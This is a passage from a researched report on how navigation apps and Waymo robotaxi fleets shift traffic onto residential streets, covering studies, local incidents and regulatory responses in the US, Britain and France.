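In France, Waze had 1.3 million daily users in 2022, Google Maps 2.2 million and Apple's maps 1.2 million, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns' streets*. The people interviewed for the article about traffic in small towns criticised Waze most, because it prioritises avoiding slowdowns. One interviewee, a Mr Combe, objected that Waze uses its own road classification instead of the official French one. A street that leads to a school or hospital shouldn't attract heavy traffic, but on Waze's map it looks like any other town street.

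This complaint is more specific than most of those from California, and the companies could act on it without giving up fast routes in general. But AlgorithmWatch's account relies on interviews and doesn't establish how much of the towns' traffic came from the apps.

### The price of a busier street

House prices give some idea of what residents lose to traffic. Kashner and Ross (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Traffic Externalities*, estimated the monthly traffic on every street in the Boston region in 2010 and 2018 and compared it with house sales. They estimated that the same house was worth 20 percent less on a busy street (75th percentile of traffic) than on a quiet one (25th percentile). Adding the same number of cars to a street that was already busy lowered values by only 2.7 percent.

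Such a comparison can mislead because traffic may rise where a neighbourhood is changing for other reasons. Kashner and Ross therefore used only the changes in traffic caused by congestion becoming more or less frequent across the whole region. These shifts in congestion affect traffic differently from street to street, even if everyone makes the same trips, because only some households can avoid a jam by taking another route. Kashner and Ross name routing apps and ride-hailing as two of the shocks behind the change in congestion.

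The study doesn't separate the effect of the apps from that of the other shocks, so the 20 percent figure reflects the effect of traffic from any source. It also calculates traffic on small streets instead of counting it, assuming that households take the best route for current speeds. That assumption fits drivers with an app in 2018 better than drivers without one in 2010.

The median household would pay about $3.50 to avoid one more car a month on its street, so ten extra cars every weekday would cost it roughly $750. The amount households would pay per monthly car ranges from 5 cents at the 10th percentile to $32 at the 90th.

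If the first cars on a quiet street do the most damage, an app that spreads its users over many quiet streets to avoid jams may harm residents more than one that keeps the detour on a few busy streets.

### Minutes and fuel saved

Arora, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and found that users of the app saved 6.5 percent of their travel time and cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7 percent on average. Users whom the app sent on a different route from their original one saved 12.5 percent of their travel time, or two and a half minutes on a 20-minute trip, and cut their emissions by 3.4 percent. These figures suggest that about half of the users got a different route.

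Most of these researchers worked at Google, and the savings come from a simulation, not from timed trips. The simulation used traffic from the Covid-19 pandemic, when roads were emptier, and Arora and colleagues expected greater emission savings as congestion returned. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024), a later simulation study, gives reason to doubt this. It combined GPS records of real trips with routes recommended by Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom, and varied the share of drivers who follow them. In light traffic the services cut emissions. In heavy traffic they cut emissions when few drivers used them, but the benefit weakened, vanished or reversed as more joined.

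The two results are compatible, because one measures what a user gains and the other measures the effect on the whole city as the number of users grows. The second matters more to non-participants. It also agrees with Metz, who argues that everyone gained when few people had live route guidance, because drivers who left a jam shortened it for those who stayed. Metz argues that the net benefit is less clear now.

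Apps are probably most useful when something unusual happens and habit becomes a poor guide. Metz cites a modelling study of the 2016 Olympics in Rio de Janeiro, in which drivers who kept to their usual routes took up to 7 percent longer than drivers who each took the quickest one. Directing drivers for the common good would have saved little more time. Apps also give users reliable arrival times. Google's predictions are accurate for more than 97 percent of trips, according to Lau, who doesn't define "accurate". Metz regards this reliability as probably the main benefit of the apps, because people mind an unpredictable trip more than a slow one. Predicting arrival times doesn't harm residents, and an app could do it while keeping drivers on main roads.

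### Public roads, posted rules and map errors

When Leonia closed its streets, Waze applauded the town and added that spreading congestion over public roads was a problem "that existed long before GPS apps". The history of Leonia and Sherman Oaks supports this. The people who answer residents on Waze's forum, who don't necessarily represent the company, point to the law. A reply to *Request for help*, a post about a street in Georgia, states that Waze can't restrict traffic where no legal restriction exists. Another, in *Avoiding Neighborhood Cut Throughs*, states that Waze does not generally disable legal routes.

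The law doesn't require an app to recommend every road that is legal to use, and Waze already adds hidden time penalties to some quick, legal routes. For long trips, it has also steered drivers away from small streets to save computing. Google did something similar in its ten-city experiment when it treated congested roads as slower than they were. Either company could therefore make its app less likely to choose residential streets, without any new road signs. Competition explains better than the law why they might not, because an app that did this alone would offer its users slower routes than its rivals would.

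Apps generally seem to follow posted rules, though with delays. According to KALW, when Fremont put up a new sign and reported it, Waze updated its map quickly, but Google Maps took more than three months, even though Google owns Waze. Rules also restrict the people they are meant to protect. In *No thoroughfare street in Studio City, CA*, a Los Angeles resident complained of blocked driveways, and the suggested remedy was for the city to ban a right turn from 7 to 10 a.m. The ban would apply to the neighbours too unless the city exempted them.

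Reporting errors helps only where the map is wrong, and Leonia's map correctly showed its side streets as open. Zeigler had talked to the companies for some time and concluded that they would stop routing drivers onto those streets only if the town restricted access.

A Waze spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times in 2015 that the app sent users on a variety of routes to avoid causing jams of its own, and that the company had seen no data showing unusually high use of one residential street. Waze had about 2 million users in the area and held the only records that could show whether this was true, but the statement included no figures. Even if Waze was spreading out its own users, Google Maps could be sending drivers down the same street, and Metz points out that one provider's algorithm would not take account of another's.

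### How much of the growth is due to apps

For a short time, Britain's official traffic estimates seemed to show that navigation apps had a large effect on minor roads. In those estimates, traffic on minor roads rose by 26 percent in the decade to 2019, while traffic on major roads rose by 12 percent. Metz looked for the cause by elimination. The number of delivery vans had grown, but vans made up only 15 percent of traffic on urban minor roads, and traffic-calming schemes would have reduced traffic. Metz concluded that the most likely main cause was digital navigation, which let drivers from elsewhere use roads that only locals had known.

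Five months later, the government withdrew most of the reported growth. The Department for Transport's *Minor road traffic estimates review* (2022) found that its once-a-decade survey had included more busy roads in 2019 than in 2009. The survey had also treated dead-end streets differently in the two years and combined inner and outer London. On one small road, the 2009 survey recorded 23,093 vehicles a day, almost certainly because someone had counted the main road beside it. The table shows traffic growth from 2009 to 2019 before and after the corrections.

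| Minor roads | Growth as first published | Growth after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 26% | 10% |
| London | 58% | 0% |
| Urban | 27% | 6% |
| Rural | 24% | 15% |
| B roads (the larger minor roads) | 33% | 1% |
| Smaller roads | 24% | 13% |

In the revised estimates, traffic grew 11 percent on minor roads from 2010 to 2019, about the same as on major roads. If apps had moved much traffic from major roads to minor ones, traffic should have grown faster on minor roads, especially in cities, where main roads jam most often. Growth was stronger in the countryside, although the split between urban and rural roads is less precise than the rest of the table. London's minor roads carried 8.0 billion vehicle miles in both 2010 and 2019. Transport for London's *Travel in London 2023* (2023) likewise finds broadly stable traffic over the decade in all available data.

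Apps can also take cars off local roads. Metz describes a 16-mile trip from north London to the town of Ware, for which Google Maps recommended a detour by the M25 motorway to save four minutes. When the government widened that motorway, traffic rose far more than forecast, and Metz suspects that much of it was local drivers. Such shifts could nearly cancel out across a whole country while traffic on particular streets rose or fell a lot.

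National figures are also too coarse to detect a shift that residents would notice. If apps moved 1 percent of the traffic on Britain's major roads to minor ones, traffic on minor roads would rise by less than 2 percent, whereas the review alone changed the 2019 estimate by 13 percent. If all the diverted cars used streets that together carry a twentieth of minor-road traffic, traffic on those streets would rise by more than a third.

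The British evidence shows that most of the boom in traffic on minor roads never happened, so apps cannot have caused it. Apps may account for a little of the 10 percent growth that remains, or for none of it. Nearly all of that growth came between 2013 and 2017, when app use was spreading but the economy was also recovering, and traffic barely grew in the next two years.

The case that apps add traffic is stronger for single streets near a bottleneck, though nobody has measured how much they add. Apps plausibly account for much of the traffic on Leonia's side streets when the bridge is jammed, since drivers who don't know the area could hardly find those streets without help. On Mission Boulevard in Fremont, 40 percent of cars are passing through, and apps must account for less than that, because some of those drivers would have left the freeway anyway. Google and Waze could measure the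 effect, as they have records of the routes they recommended and of the drivers who followed them.

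## Observations of robotaxi fleets on city streets

A navigation app plans trips that people want to make, but a robotaxi operator also has to send its cars somewhere after passengers get out. In the cases that reached the news, residents complained mostly about these empty cars.

### What an operator decides between rides

California's regulator requires robotaxi companies to report their miles in three parts: waiting or moving to a better place to wait, driving to a confirmed pickup, and carrying a passenger. The companies have choices to make in each part.

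The operator decides in which part of the city a car waits for its next ride, and whether it parks, keeps driving or goes to a depot to charge. Cars that wait for the same expected riders can end up on the same few blocks. A depot concentrates traffic even more. If 200 cars each charge there twice a day, they pass the houses on the depot's street 800 times arriving and leaving, or about once every two minutes, day and night.

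When a rider books, the operator chooses which car to send and its route to the pickup. Once the passenger is aboard, the operator chooses the route more like a navigation app does. A Waymo representative told Tech Brew (2023) that the route depends on many things, including traffic and the side of the street where the rider wants to get out, but could not say exactly why a car would make four left turns instead of one right.

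The operator or a regulator can also close some roads to the cars. The cars then take the next best road, which may be a smaller one.

Competition gives navigation companies a reason to keep offering side streets, but it hardly applies to empty robotaxis, so an operator could keep them on main roads with little disadvantage.

### Two miles in five

*Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analyses the regulator's data on Waymo from August 2023 to December 2025, which cover 86 million miles and nearly 14 million trips. Passengers were aboard for 53.6 percent of the miles. Platform Aeronaut republishes the filings and has figures up to June 2026, but its 2026 totals leave out anything Waymo withheld.

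| Month | Miles driven | Waiting or repositioning | Driving to a pickup | With a passenger | Empty miles per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 0.4 million | 32% | 20% | 48% | 2.9 |
| December 2024 | 3.3 million | 38% | 13% | 49% | 3.1 |
| December 2025 | 8.4 million | 31% | 12% | 57% | 2.9 |
| June 2026 | 9.0 million | 26% | 15% | 58% | 2.8 |

The passenger share has risen mainly because rides got longer. Abdelhalim reports that empty miles per trip fell from 5.1 in August 2023 to about 2.8, mostly in the first four months. Since then the monthly figure has stayed between 2.6 and 3.5 while the number of trips has grown more than eighteenfold, so each new ride still adds nearly three empty miles.

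From April to June 2026, 41 percent of the miles were empty. If Hubbard's third-quarter figure of nearly half uses the same definition, the share rose again over the summer.

Human drivers also travel empty between fares. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo' Traffic* (2026) describes a report by a research programme at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans, which shares a parent company with Streetsblog. For every mile with a passenger, Waymo's California cars drive 0.71 miles empty, and ride-hailing cars in New York drive 0.49. Waymo's cars therefore drive about 15 percent more total miles per passenger mile. But the two figures come from different places, and Abdelhalim cites an estimate that over 40 percent of ordinary ride-hailing miles are empty, about the same as Waymo's share.

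### Fifty cars on a dead-end street

In October 2021, residents of 15th Avenue in San Francisco's Richmond District noticed that Waymo's test cars kept driving into their dead-end block, turning round and leaving. One resident said up to 50 came on some days, and neighbours seldom saw a passenger, according to CBS News' *Self-driving cars keep turning down a dead-end San Francisco street*. Another neighbour thought the visits had been going on for six to eight weeks. The cars still had a human at the wheel for emergencies.

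In a statement quoted by Government Technology, Waymo said its cars going north on 15th Avenue had to make a U-turn because the city had put up signs to limit traffic on nearby Lake Street under its Slow Streets programme. A measure to protect one residential street had sent the cars onto another. This explains the U-turns, but not why so many cars were going up 15th Avenue in the first place.

In spring 2026, empty Waymos began circling the cul-de-sacs around Battleview Drive in northwest Atlanta. Residents had first seen them about two months before the story broke in mid-May, and had lately seen them in groups, according to Good Morning America's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (2026). One resident thought that 50 had come through between six and seven the previous morning. This estimate was from memory, and a car that circled would count more than once. But cars enter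 and leave a cul-de-sac the same way, so 50 visits would mean 100 passes by the houses near the entrance, or an average of one every 36 seconds.

A resident put out a neon sign shaped like a child to keep robotaxis away. The Waymos that arrived next blocked one another while trying to turn around and jammed the street. Human drivers would probably have backed out one by one, but these cars all ran the same software and had the same problem at the same moment.

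Waymo told ABC News that it had already worked with its fleet partner "to address this routing behavior". It told Fox News, for *Swarm of empty, driverless Waymos overrun Atlanta neighborhood*, that it places cars in areas where people often hail them. The early hour is consistent with cars spreading out before the first morning riders, but neither statement explains why the cars circled instead of parking.

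Leonia had to close its side streets to outside drivers. In Atlanta, a single company, Waymo, could change the behaviour of all the cars at once, and it said it was already acting by the time the national press called.

### Parking, or driving round the block

In June 2026, residents of Westchester, a Los Angeles neighbourhood near the airport, complained about parked Waymos. One resident, Chuck Hudson, said the cars stopped outside his house six to twelve times a day, sometimes at one or two in the morning, with headlights shining into the windows and reversing alarms sounding. Parking was already scarce because air travellers leave their cars there for free, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026). Another resident was unbothered and said the cars usually came and went quickly.

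Waymo replied that parking between trips reduces congestion, saves energy and keeps cars close to riders. The local council member, Traci Park, said the practice broke city rules and that Waymo had agreed to stop it in Westchester. By then the cars had left Hudson's block, though Hudson said they were still on other streets nearby.

Robotaxis add less traffic when they park between trips. According to the Hunter College report, robotaxis in California spend about 58 percent of their empty time parked, and each one-point drop in that share raises empty driving by 1.5 percent. If the share were 25 percent in New York, where parking is scarcer, empty driving would rise by about half, or some 62,000 miles a day. A city that bans robotaxis from parking on residential streets may therefore get more of the empty driving that Atlanta's residents complained about, unless it gives the cars somewhere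 else to wait.

Adam Millard-Ball's *The Autonomous Vehicle Parking Problem* (2019) explains why owners might have self-driving cars circle instead of paying to park. Suppose a meter costs $4 an hour and the car costs 15 cents a mile to run. Circling at 20 miles an hour costs $3 an hour, which is less than parking. In traffic moving at 2 miles an hour, circling costs only 30 cents an hour. Owners of empty cars therefore save money when traffic is slow, and their cars help slow it. Millard-Ball's simulation, which uses data from downtown San Francisco, suggests that self-driving cars could more than double vehicle travel to, from and within dense city centres, partly because people would drive more often if they no longer paid to park.

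Robotaxis have less reason to circle instead of parking than a commuter's car that stands idle all day. By the end of 2025 a Waymo waited about 18 minutes between passengers, and it earns nothing while it circles. A Waymo spokesman told Streetsblog SF that the company has an interest in cutting empty miles because it owns its cars. The 58 percent suggests that free kerb space is still easy to find in California. Millard-Ball's mechanism would matter more in a city centre where every space has a meter.

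### The Fourth of July in San Francisco

On 4 July 2026, more people than the city expected came to watch the fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge, many in their own cars. Dozens of Waymos got stuck afterwards in the Presidio, the park beside the bridge, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

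*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary that Waymo's cars had stopped in traffic lanes by the end of the July 4th show, "ultimately bringing traffic to a standstill". Lurie asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, more information for local agencies, and proof from Waymo that its cars can cope before it deploys them. Waymo answered that it had served some of the city's biggest events, including World Cup games and the Super Bowl. The article also reports that during a power cut in December 2025, Waymos blocked streets because they could not get through junctions without working signals.

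A stopped car can cause far more delay than a moving one. Suppose 600 cars an hour use a lane that could carry 1,200, and a robotaxi blocks it for 15 minutes. By then 150 cars are waiting, and the queue takes another 15 minutes to clear. In total, 300 cars are delayed by an average of seven and a half minutes each. The models of fleets in equilibrium leave out this kind of delay, which even an operator with a small fleet share can cause. It gets worse if many cars from one fleet fail together, as they did in the Presidio and in the power cut.

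Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the July jam Waymo caused. Barmann (2026) reported in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that Uber, which competes with Waymo for riders, sent the city a letter blaming Waymo for several of the obstructions. The crowd alone would have caused long queues.

### Off the freeways

Waymo began carrying the public on freeways in late 2025, which cut ride times in the San Francisco Bay Area by as much as half, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. The company suspended the service in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and later resumed it. In November, three Waymos entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 and another appeared to try to get past a police traffic break. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that California's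 Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing them for repeatedly entering work zones.

Waymo also stopped freeway driving in its other markets and called this a temporary step to evaluate its performance (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It had allowed freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

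Without freeways, long trips move to surface streets. A 12-mile ride with a mile of street at each end uses 2 miles of street when the freeway is open and about 12 when it is closed. The ride also takes longer, so the operator needs more cars to carry the same number of people. Empty cars that used the freeway to return to a busy district also have to take the streets.

Most rides are too short for the suspension of freeway driving to matter. In April 2026 the average Waymo trip in California covered 3.9 miles with the passenger aboard. In June, the first full month after the suspension began in May, Waymo made 4 percent fewer trips per day than in May, and the average drive to a pickup rose from 0.96 to 1.03 miles. The suspension may have caused some of this, but so may the season, and the filings don't show how many miles Waymo drove on each kind of road. Most of the effect is probably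 on the streets beside freeways, as it is when navigation apps send drivers around a jam.

The department restricted Waymo in order to protect construction workers and other people on the freeway. The cars use other streets instead, which makes the residents of those streets worse off, though probably only slightly at the fleet's present size.

### What Uber and Lyft did to traffic

The closest large record of rival operators on the same streets comes from Uber and Lyft in San Francisco. In 2016 the two companies together had up to 6,000 cars on the city's roads at a time, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025). Bloomberg's estimate for Waymo in September 2026 was a fifth of that.

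Erhardt and co-authors (2019), in *Do Transportation Network Companies Decrease or Increase Congestion?*, compared traffic in 2010, when ride-hailing had barely begun, with traffic in 2016. They combined measured traffic speeds with data on the two ride-hailing companies' cars, collected from the companies' own online systems. To account for other changes, such as more residents and jobs, they also ran the city's travel model for 2016 without ride-hailing. Measured weekday delay rose by 62 percent between the two years, compared with 22 percent in the model without ride-hailing.

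The SFCTA cites the study as finding that ride-hailing caused about half of the growth in congestion, but the share calculated from these two numbers would be nearer two-thirds. Both estimates depend on the model, because any growth in delay that the model misses is attributed to ride-hailing.

Later studies also found more congestion, but the effects were smaller. Diao, Kong and Zhao's *Impacts of Transportation Network Companies on Urban Mobility* (2021) compared American metropolitan areas before and after ride-hailing companies arrived. Congestion became 0.9 percent more intense and lasted 4.5 percent longer, while public transport lost 8.9 percent of its riders and car ownership hardly changed. Tarduno's *The Congestion Costs of Uber and Lyft* (2021) compared traffic speeds in Austin before and after both companies suddenly left in May 2016. The results suggest that the two had slowed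 daytime traffic by about 2.3 percent, or some 40 seconds on a half-hour trip. A larger effect in San Francisco is plausible because the city is denser than most of these places and ride-hailing cars crowded into its centre.

Uber and Lyft drivers choose their own routes, so they count as independent drivers in the theory. The studies measure what happens when two companies compete to put more cars on the road and some riders stop taking the bus. They are a better guide to the effect of adding robotaxis than of coordinating their routes.

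The effect of robotaxis on traffic is also hard to isolate in San Francisco's recent figures. Weekday vehicle counts rose 4 percent from 2023 to 2025 but remained at 92 percent of their 2019 level, according to SFCTA's *Congestion Management Program 2025* (2025). In spring 2025, Waymo's cars were driving very roughly 1.5 percent as many miles as all the traffic in the city. Even if none of their trips replaced another car's, they would account for little more than a third of the 4 percent rise.

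### Rival robotaxis and the shares in the models

Uber's letter is a competitor's complaint, and the ride-hailing studies measure both companies together. The regulator's filings list each company's miles separately and cannot show whether one fleet's routes changed another's. No one seems to have published a measurement of that effect. There has been little to measure in California, where Zoox made 13,386 trips in June 2026 and Waymo made 1.35 million, by Platform Aeronaut's figures. The data are also getting worse, since Waymo stopped publishing its San Francisco trip numbers in 2025 and the SFCTA complains that companies black out much of what they file.

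Competition probably adds empty miles even if no operator reacts to another's routes. The average distance from a rider to the nearest idle car is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of idle cars, if they are scattered at random over a city. If Waymo's idle cars in California belonged to two equal companies with separate apps, each would have half as many, and the average drive to a pickup would lengthen by about 40 percent, from 1.03 miles to 1.46. That would raise total driving by about 6 percent. An app that offered riders the nearest car of either company would avoid the extra driving.

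Coordinated routing needs much larger fleets than today's to have an effect. If Bloomberg's fleet estimates are right, Waymo's cars in California each drive about 140 miles a day, so 1,200 cars around San Francisco drive about 170,000 miles. The SFCTA's *TNCs Today* (2017) put Uber and Lyft's driving at 570,000 miles on a typical weekday, or about 6.5 percent of all driving in the city. On that basis, Waymo's share in 2026 is at most about 2 percent, and less if many of its miles are in the suburbs to the south.

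| Case | Fleet share |
|---|---|
| Tesla or Waymo in Austin, 2026 | Well below 1% |
| Waymo in San Francisco, 2026 | At most about 2% |
| Wan's two roads: share above which a fleet changes travel times | 10% |
| Example with three parallel roads: the same threshold | About 25% |
| Learning cars in the Csömör and Ingolstadt simulations | 31% and 40% |
| Battifarano and Qian: smallest fleet that could bring Sioux Falls to the system optimum | 33% |
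| The same for Pittsburgh | 83% |

Even on Pigou's roads, a fleet with 2 percent of the traffic would save outsiders only 36 seconds on an hour-long trip. So the present fleets are probably too small for their choice of routes to change other people's journey times noticeably, except when their cars block a lane.

These shares are citywide averages. Fifty cars between six and seven in the morning may be nearly all the traffic in a cul-de-sac, even if the operator's share of traffic across Atlanta is small. A resident's loss depends on how many cars pass the house, and an operator with a few hundred cars can send fifty down one street.

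Waymo plans to have five times as many cars by the end of 2027. If its San Francisco fleet grew in proportion, it would have about 6,000 cars there, as many as Uber and Lyft had on the road in 2016. Those cars could make up as much as a tenth of the city's traffic, which is the threshold in Wan's example. The added cars would cause delays before the fleet reached that size, because each one takes up road space however the operator routes it.

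## What towns and governments have done, and with what effect

Towns have more control over their streets than over the companies that send cars down them, so many have started with signs, speed humps and bollards, which apply to every driver. Legal duties for navigation services and most rules for robotaxi fleets came later.

### Streets closed to outsiders

When Leonia closed about 60 side streets to outsiders in January 2018, residents put tags in their cars to show that they lived there. Other drivers faced a penalty of $200 or up to 15 days in jail, according to the judge's opinion in the lawsuit that followed, *Jacqueline Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* (Bariso, 2018).

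A fine that large can deter drivers even if police rarely impose it. A driver who values an hour at $20 gains $1.33 by saving four minutes, so the fine outweighs the gain if police catch more than one offender in 150. But Leonia had only 18 police officers, according to the Associated Press's *NJ borough that closed roads turning to friendlier signage* (2018). News 12's *Judge rules Leonia's local road restriction is invalid* reported that, according to the borough's attorney, the ban was never enforced.

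The mayor nevertheless reported far fewer cars within a month, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018), though this was an impression, not a traffic count. Navigation apps may explain the reported drop. The police chief told the Butler Eagle that Waze had changed its map to show the closures, so drivers who didn't know the area no longer saw the shortcut.

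Within weeks of Leonia's ban, shops complained that they were losing customers, and the borough put up friendlier signs. Some people in neighbouring Englewood could not drive down their own streets. Angelina Rivera could not turn right out of hers, and a Leonia police officer told her to make a U-turn, according to News 12's *Leonia road restrictions impact neighboring Englewood drivers*. Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who drove home through Leonia every day, sued the borough because the ban forced her into the traffic heading for New York.

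New Jersey's transport department joined the lawsuit, and in August 2018 Bariso struck down the ordinances. Under state law, a local traffic rule that affects a state road has no force unless the state's transport commissioner approves it, and this covers any rule that applies at a junction with a state road or within 500 feet of one. Many of the closed streets open onto Grand Avenue, a state road, and Leonia had never obtained approval. The borough asked the judge to strike out only those streets. Bariso refused because the few remaining closures would not have kept traffic out, and added that state law gave towns no power to create "no through" streets.

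Leonia tried again in September 2018. One ordinance closed 40 roads for up to nine hours a day, and another covered 20 more roads that needed state approval, according to Olohan's *Street fight moves back to court room*. The commissioner rejected the new ordinances in October 2020, and the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey upheld that decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022). The borough had relied on a traffic report from 1998 and had not supplied the engineer's certificate that the law requires.

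The commissioner also relied on the state's own traffic counts, from which the state concluded that drivers leaving the highways to cut through to the bridge did not cause Leonia's rush-hour traffic problems. This weakens the case that apps filled Leonia's side streets, but the state opposed the ban, and the appeal court checked only whether the commissioner's decision was reasonable. The court's opinion doesn't say when the state counted, so the counts may have missed the days when traffic backs up at the bridge. The finding also wouldn't cover drivers like Rosa, who come from nearby towns and not from the highway. Leonia argued that three years of traffic counts supported its ban, but neither the commissioner nor the court agreed.

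In October 2018 Bariso had also refused to let the first ban continue while Leonia sought approval. He reasoned that residents were "simply required to leave for work or school a few minutes earlier", while the many drivers who pass through would lose more. Leonia had claimed no harm beyond needing time to correct its procedure, so he had little else to weigh. But comparing minutes, as travel-time models do, leaves out other harms to residents.

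A town that closes its streets considers its own residents' delay but, like a fleet operator, has little reason to consider the delay it causes others. The Associated Press (2018) reported that Weehawken, another New Jersey town, adopted a similar ordinance. If many towns did the same, through traffic would crowd onto the few roads still open. New Jersey's law guards against this by requiring towns to notify their neighbours and to obtain the state's approval when a rule affects a state road. Under these requirements, however, a town can spend four years on a ban and end up without one.

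### Turn bans and speed humps

A rush-hour ban on turning into a street applies to residents too, so it doesn't require tags to identify them. The Associated Press reported in 2018 that Fremont had banned some turns during commuting hours, and that several towns near Boston had redirected traffic or were seeking permission to. There appears to be no published count of how much traffic Fremont's bans removed.

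The effect depends on how much time the ban adds to the shortcut. In the earlier Fremont example, where the shortcut saves the first driver four minutes, about 360 cars an hour leave the freeway. If a turn ban diverts them to a street that takes a minute longer, about 270 still leave, and they pass different houses. To stop the diversion completely, the city would have to add four minutes to every route through town.

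If each speed hump delays a car by five seconds, twelve add a minute to the drive down the street and have the same effect on traffic as the turn ban. Every app will detect the delay without anyone reporting it. But humps also slow residents, buses and ambulances at all hours, even when there is no through traffic. They also do little on the worst days. If an accident lengthens the freeway trip to 45 minutes, the twelve humps reduce diverted traffic only from about 1,550 cars an hour to 1,450.

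An empty robotaxi has even less reason to avoid humps, since the extra minute costs its operator almost nothing.

### Traffic filters in London

A traffic filter, such as a row of bollards or a camera, stops cars from driving through a street but lets cyclists and pedestrians pass. Drivers can still reach every house, though sometimes by a longer route. In Britain, a group of streets with such filters is called a *low-traffic neighbourhood*, and the main roads around it are called boundary roads.

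London's boroughs created many low traffic neighbourhoods during the pandemic. Thomas and Aldred (2023), in *Changes in motor traffic in London's Low Traffic Neighbourhoods and boundary roads*, combined traffic counts for 46 of them, in 11 boroughs, that opened between May 2020 and May 2021. They adjusted for the general change in traffic in central, inner and outer London over the same period, which matters because the pandemic emptied many roads.

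Thomas and Aldred report that average traffic on streets inside the low-traffic neighbourhoods fell from 1,780 vehicles a day to 930. The share of these streets carrying fewer than 1,000 vehicles a day, a rough threshold for a quiet street, rose from two-fifths to about two-thirds. Traffic on boundary roads changed little on average, according to *The truth about low traffic neighbourhoods*, a page by Possible, the campaign group that helped publish the research.

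Residents of boundary roads have good reason to ask where the cars went. Adding up the drop of 850 vehicles a day on each inside street would count some cars more than once, because a driver who cuts through four streets passes four counters. If one route had carried 850 cars a day, and all of them moved to a boundary road with 12,000 vehicles a day, traffic there would rise by 7 percent. On average across all the schemes, traffic on boundary roads did not rise by that much.

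Some of the traffic probably disappeared, because filters make short car trips less convenient for people who live inside the filtered area. A study in the borough of Lambeth found that residents drove 1.3 km less a day (Imperial College London, *Low traffic neighbourhoods in London cut daily driving among residents by 1.3km*). Less driving benefits other road users, but the filters inconvenience residents who still need to drive.

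Results in some places differed from the average. TransportXtra's *LTNs bring major traffic falls on London streets, says study* reports that motor traffic rose in the borough of Newham, particularly on boundary roads, although the researchers suggest that construction on the former Olympic site may explain this. The extract in London Reconnections' *Changes in motor traffic in London's Low Traffic Neighbourhoods* says that some districts published no monitoring and that nobody evaluates the schemes for the whole city. Councils with unfavourable results may have been less willing to publish them.

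Vehicle counts can also miss delay, the harm that matters most on a main road. When a road jams, fewer cars may pass the counter each hour, so the count can fall while the queue grows. To test whether a filter slows buses on the boundary road, a borough would also have to measure journey times.

The London schemes are the best evidence here that a town can remove cut-through traffic without pushing all of it onto neighbouring streets. They work whether or not drivers use a navigation app. But filters could cause a new problem with robotaxis, because they turn through streets into dead ends like the one in San Francisco where Waymo's test cars kept turning round. An empty car sent to wait in a filtered street would have to pass the same houses twice.

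### Reports to the app companies

Waze runs a free exchange in which public authorities report road closures and receive its data on jams and crashes. This helps authorities correct the map, but it doesn't give towns any say over the app's routing on streets that are legally open.

According to CBS News, Waze changed its map when Leonia closed streets to outsiders, and the judge who struck down the ban required the borough to tell Waze and other apps that outsiders could use the streets again. Even a valid rule takes effect at different times in different apps, as Fremont found with its new sign.

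Some residents have tried to mislead the apps instead. In Takoma Park, Maryland, a man reported fake crashes and speed traps on his street every rush hour until Waze removed him after two weeks, according to a 2016 Washington Post article. The method is unlikely to work for long, since the phones of drivers who take the street anyway show that traffic is moving. If it did work, the cars would go to the next street.

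### France's duty to avoid secondary roads

France regulates navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze through a climate law of August 2021 and a decree of 3 August 2022. The decree requires them to tell users how much greenhouse gas and air pollution each suggested route would cause, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Decree No 2022-1119 relating to digital travel assistance services* (2022).

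For side streets, the important words are in article 3. Services must "strive" to suggest a route that avoids "the massive use of secondary roads not intended for heavy traffic", as translated from the text in Potier, in *Circulation routière sur les territoires et assistants de navigation*, a member of parliament's written question from May 2023. The government's reply explains how the duty works:

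1. The authority that controls traffic on a road, often the mayor, classifies the road as secondary, in line with the local mobility plan if there is one.
2. The classification goes into a national map database run by France's mapping agency.
3. The apps take it into account when they calculate routes, except during certain events on the main roads, such as closures, accidents, roadworks and bad weather.

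Unlike a closure, this leaves the street open to everyone, so residents and their visitors keep their access. It binds every app, so none is at a disadvantage. Drivers who know the shortcut can still take it.

The exception does not cover ordinary rush-hour congestion, so the duty still applies then. But when an accident blocks the main road, the apps may send drivers down secondary roads freely, and that is when the pressure on side streets is highest. In the Fremont example, an accident more than quadrupled the number of diverted cars.

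The wording is also weak. According to the government, the law prohibits services from promoting massive use of secondary roads to relieve main ones, but the decree only requires them to strive to avoid it. Neither text, as presented in the parliamentary exchange, gives the number of cars that would count as massive. Suppose Google Maps, Waze and Apple's maps together send 400 cars an hour down a secondary road, in proportion to their daily users in France in 2022. Google Maps would account for about 190 of the cars, Waze for 110 and Apple for 100, and each company could argue that its own share is not massive.

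Potier complained that elected officials still saw heavy traffic, especially goods vehicles, on small roads, and that apps still suggested the shortest or quickest route past schools and hospitals. When the government replied in October 2023, fourteen months after the decree, the mapping agency was still planning an online service that would let towns edit the road database themselves, and a separate tool for recording lorry restrictions was still in development. Apps can hardly avoid secondary roads that their data doesn't identify as secondary. The reply mentioned no inspections or penalties.

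### Europe's rules on traffic data

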